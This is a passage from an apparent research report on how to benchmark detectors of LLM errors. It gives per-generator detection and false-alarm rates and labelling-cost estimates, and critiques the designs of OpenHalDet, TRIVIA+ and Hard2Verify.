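| B's own model | 66% | 8% | 50% | 5% |
| P | 74% | 7% | 70% | 8% |
| Q | 70% | 9% | 61% | 9% |
| R | 63% | 8% | 62% | 10% |
| S | 60% | 10% | 52% | 11% |
| T | 52% | 9% | 50% | 10% |
| U | 47% | 11% | 41% | 12% |
| Average, unrelated generators (P to U) | 61% | 9% | 56% | 10% |
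| Average, all generators | 58% | 8% | 55% | 9% |

On the unrelated generators, A leads B by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points. Each detector's average is much less certain, at about plus or minus 11 points. The lead can be estimated more precisely because A and B mostly do poorly on the same generators. These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of generators but not from the choice of questions.

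A is the better choice for checking a mixture of models like P to U. B is better for checking A's own model, since it caught 55 of the 100 errors and A caught 35, but B also had a higher false alarm rate on that model's answers, at 9% compared with 4%.

### What the labels cost

ReaLMistake's annotators spent about 90 hours on 900 answers, or 6 minutes per answer. For Hard2Verify, experts spent more than 500 hours on 200 olympiad solutions, or at least 2.5 hours per solution.

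Spreading the same number of wrong answers over six generators adds no labelling work if all six are wrong equally often. Strong generators need much more labelling because they make fewer errors. To find 150 wrong answers, annotators would have to check about 300 answers from a model that is wrong half the time, but 3,000 from one that is wrong 5% of the time. At ReaLMistake's pace, this would take 30 hours for the weaker model and 300 for the stronger one. At Hard2Verify's pace, it would take 750 and 7,500 hours.

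Questions with known final answers take less work to label because a program can do most of the checking, although it will miss faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer. Benchmark builders can use the correct answers that annotators find to measure false alarms.

When only one model matters, a single-generator benchmark is cheaper and more accurate. Suppose a company wants to know how well a detector will check its chatbot. If detection rates vary between generators by 6 points, even a perfect average over other models would predict the chatbot's rate only to within about 12 points. Testing the detector on about 100 wrong answers from the chatbot itself would estimate the rate to within 10 points.

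If the chatbot is wrong a tenth of the time, annotators would need to check about 1,000 of its answers, which would take 100 hours at ReaLMistake's pace. The result would include any own-model effect. But the company would need new labels after a major update to the chatbot, and it couldn't use the result to choose a detector for another model.

### What recent benchmarks do

The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 follow some of these practices. The table compares OpenHalDet with TRIVIA+, by Chen and colleagues, and Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues.

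| | OpenHalDet | TRIVIA+ | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | Four, plus a fifth on some datasets | Three, one of them unnamed | Three |
| Questions | Same for every generator | Same for every generator | From a shared pool |
| Source of labels | GPT-4o-mini | People | People |
| Tests LLMs on both their own and other models' answers | No | Unclear, because of the unnamed generator | Yes |

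OpenHalDet has the widest range of tasks, with 17 datasets that include programming, summarising and using software tools. Two Llama and two Qwen models answered all of them, and Llama 3.3 70B provided results for seven of the datasets. All detectors tested on a generator receive the same answers from it, and the paper reports scores separately for each generator. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to these Llama and Qwen models, which amounts to treating the generators as fixed.

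Each detector is tested only on answers from the model it uses. The self-evaluation detector asks each model to grade its own answers, and the probes use the activations of the model that wrote the answers. On RAGTruth's questions, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.54 for Qwen3 14B. Unless each model also grades the other's answers, we can't tell whether Llama is the better judge or its errors are easier to spot.

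OpenHalDet's published confidence intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test answers, and some of its test sets are very small. On 33 test answers from Llama 3.2 3B to HumanEval programming problems, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.87, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.97.

The researchers also used the test answers to decide whether a high detector score indicates error or correctness. No AUROC in their main table is below 0.5, which suggests that they chose whichever direction gave the better result. If so, a detector with no skill would average an AUROC of nearly 0.6 on a set as small as HumanEval. Choosing the direction using the training answers would avoid this.

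Chen and colleagues propose seven desirable properties for detector benchmarks, including natural errors, human-checked labels and several generators. TRIVIA+ has up to six human labels per answer. None of the seven concerns whether a detector is related to a generator. Because one generator remains unnamed, nobody outside the project can produce a ranking that excludes related pairs of detectors and generators.

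Hard2Verify comes closest to a crossed design, but its three generators are also among the detectors being compared. Ranking those three on errors from unrelated models would require new generators and, at Hard2Verify's pace, about 250 more hours of expert labelling for every 100 solutions.
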